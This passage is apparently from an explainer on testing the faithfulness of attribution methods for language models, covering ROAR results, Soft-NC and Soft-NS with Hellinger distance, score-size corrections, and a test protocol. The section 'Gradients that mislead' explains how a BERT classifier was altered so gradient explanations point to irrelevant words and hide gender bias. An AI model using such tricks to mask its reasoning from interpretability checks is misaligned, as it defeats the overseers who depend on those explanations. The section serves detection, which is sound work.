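| Gradient norm | – | 12.2 | – | 28.5 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 27.3 |
| IG | 31.8 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 29.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 28.5 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | – | 41.1 | – |

On SST-2, integrated gradients (IG) barely beat the gradient norm when the signs of its attributions were discarded, and keeping them more than doubled its result. The 2024 paper lists the earlier Recursive ROAR results next to its absolute scores, so the finding that IG is no better than plain gradients may be partly due to discarding the signs.

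Madsen and colleagues expected beam search and leave-one-out to do well because beam search looks for the masking order that gives the best result on the test itself, and leave-one-out directly measures the effect of masking. Training on masked text makes the damaged inputs familiar to the model, but the test still favours explainers that use masks. The advantage isn't overwhelming on every dataset, since IG matched leave-one-out on bAbI-2.

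Madsen and colleagues also suggest that the new training makes some explanations more faithful. They don't compare the results directly with ordinary models, because they consider the test invalid for models that haven't learned to handle masks. The method requires fine-tuning a model that has a mask token, and they leave extending it to left-to-right models for future work.

### Keeping the same amount of text

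For left-to-right models, some researchers use soft perturbation, which removes words at random according to their scores. If a token has a score of 0.8, the software keeps its embedding with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise sets it to zero. It then measures how much the probabilities of all possible next tokens have changed, using the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = √(½ × sum over tokens of (√p − √q)²)

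Here p and q are a token's probabilities before and after the perturbation. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no tokens in common. The metrics divide it by the distance for an input made up entirely of zeros:

Soft-NC = H(original, text with high-scoring tokens mostly removed) / H(original, all zeros)

Soft-NS = 1 − H(original, text with high-scoring tokens mostly kept) / H(original, all zeros), or 0 if this is negative

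Higher values are better for both. The Hellinger distance is also less flat than probability for confident predictions. In the additive model, removing "superb" from "superb, moving film" produces 20% of the Hellinger distance caused by removing everything, compared with 6% of the drop in probability and 50% of the drop in log-odds.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that these metrics depend on the size of the scores. A method that gives every word a high score keeps most of the text, so its Soft-NS is high even if the ranking is poor. They demonstrated this with Llama on film reviews:

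| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat IG because they kept more than four times as many words. Soft-NC has a similar weakness, since larger scores remove more text. The HETA paper uses Soft-NC as its main metric, so HETA's large lead over other methods may partly reflect the size of its scores.

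Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words on average. Their square roots, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, keep 1.6 words on average and have the same ranking. They repeat this for shares from 5% to 95% and average over 15 random perturbations at each share.

With this correction, no method was clearly best on Soft-NS for either Llama or Mistral, another open language model. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average Soft-NC on both. For one of the models, this lead depends on a single dataset of yes/no questions. Soft-NC values on that dataset are between 1.6 and 2.4, while those on all the other datasets are below 1, so it dominates the average. Without it, Grad-ELLM would fall behind raw attention,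 value zeroing and DeepLIFT.

Huang and Chan also found that attribution methods did better than random scores only when the target share was above about 50%. They suggest that the model may need more context to do the task, or that the methods may rank the top words incorrectly. Another possible reason is that a prompt with most of its embeddings set to zero is unlike anything in the model's training.

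### Gradients that mislead

A method that does well on average in tests can still fail on a particular model, especially if the model's developer has something to hide. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered a BERT sentiment classifier so that its gradients pointed to irrelevant words. The altered model made the same prediction as the original for 99% of the texts, but gradient × input ranked the first word highest in 99.5% of the texts, up from 8.3%.

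This is possible because a function can have a steep slope even where its value barely changes. Suppose the log-odds of the additive model had an extra term of 0.001 × sin(10,000·x(film)). The term never changes the log-odds by more than 0.001, so it barely affects the predictions. But its slope at x(film) = 1 is about −9.5, so gradient × input gives "film" a score of −9.5, larger in magnitude than the 4 for "superb". With the same term added to the either-word model, where the other two words score zero, "film" would be the only word with a nonzero score. Saturated networks are therefore especially vulnerable, because even a small misleading slope can outweigh gradients that are close to zero.

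Exact IG would give "film" a score of −0.0003 because the steep ups and downs cancel along the path. In the experiment with the sentiment classifier, IG was the gradient method most resistant to the manipulation, ranking the first word highest in only 2.8% of the texts. A stronger manipulation raised this to 47.8%.

Wang and colleagues also tested a classifier that used gender to distinguish surgeons from physicians. After the manipulation, gradient × input gave gender pronouns less weight than the average word, while IG still showed their influence. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. False gradients don't affect methods that only run the model on altered texts, although other researchers have found ways to deceive some of these methods too. A removal test would also expose this manipulation, because removing the first word would have little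 effect on the prediction.

### A test protocol for confident predictions

A developer who wants to choose an attribution method for a particular model can combine the more reliable parts of these tests:

1. Group the test texts by confidence, for instance below 0.9, from 0.9 to 0.99, from 0.99 to 0.999, and above 0.999. Report each group separately, with the number of texts in it. In the earlier example with ten reviews, this would show at once that Method A fails on all the confident ones.
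2. Remove the same number of tokens for every method. Include several random rankings and leave-one-out for comparison.
3. Use a replacement that none of the methods used to compute its scores. For example, if IG started from zero embeddings and leave-one-out used a mask token, the test can delete the words. Then repeat the test with another replacement. If a different method wins, the test has not established which one is better.
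4. Record the drop in log-odds as well as in probability, and compare both with the drop when every word is removed.
5. Remove words until the prediction changes, and count them. Do this once with the original ranking and once with scores recomputed after each removal. If recomputing helps a lot, the text probably contains redundant evidence.
6. Measure sufficiency too, since it can recognise a word that is enough by itself even when its removal has no effect.

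A useful test can also include some texts where the correct explanation is known. One way to get them is to add an artificial cue to the training data, then check whether the explanations highlight it. Madsen and colleagues consider this the soundest of the earlier alternatives to their test, but warn that a model may behave differently on texts that contain such a cue.

To check the explanation of a single prediction, a user can replace all the top-ranked words at once, using two different replacements in turn, and compare the drops in log-odds with those from doing the same to twenty random sets of as many words. If replacing the top-ranked words does not lower the log-odds more than replacing most of the random sets, the test provides no reason to trust the ranking, even if the words look sensible.
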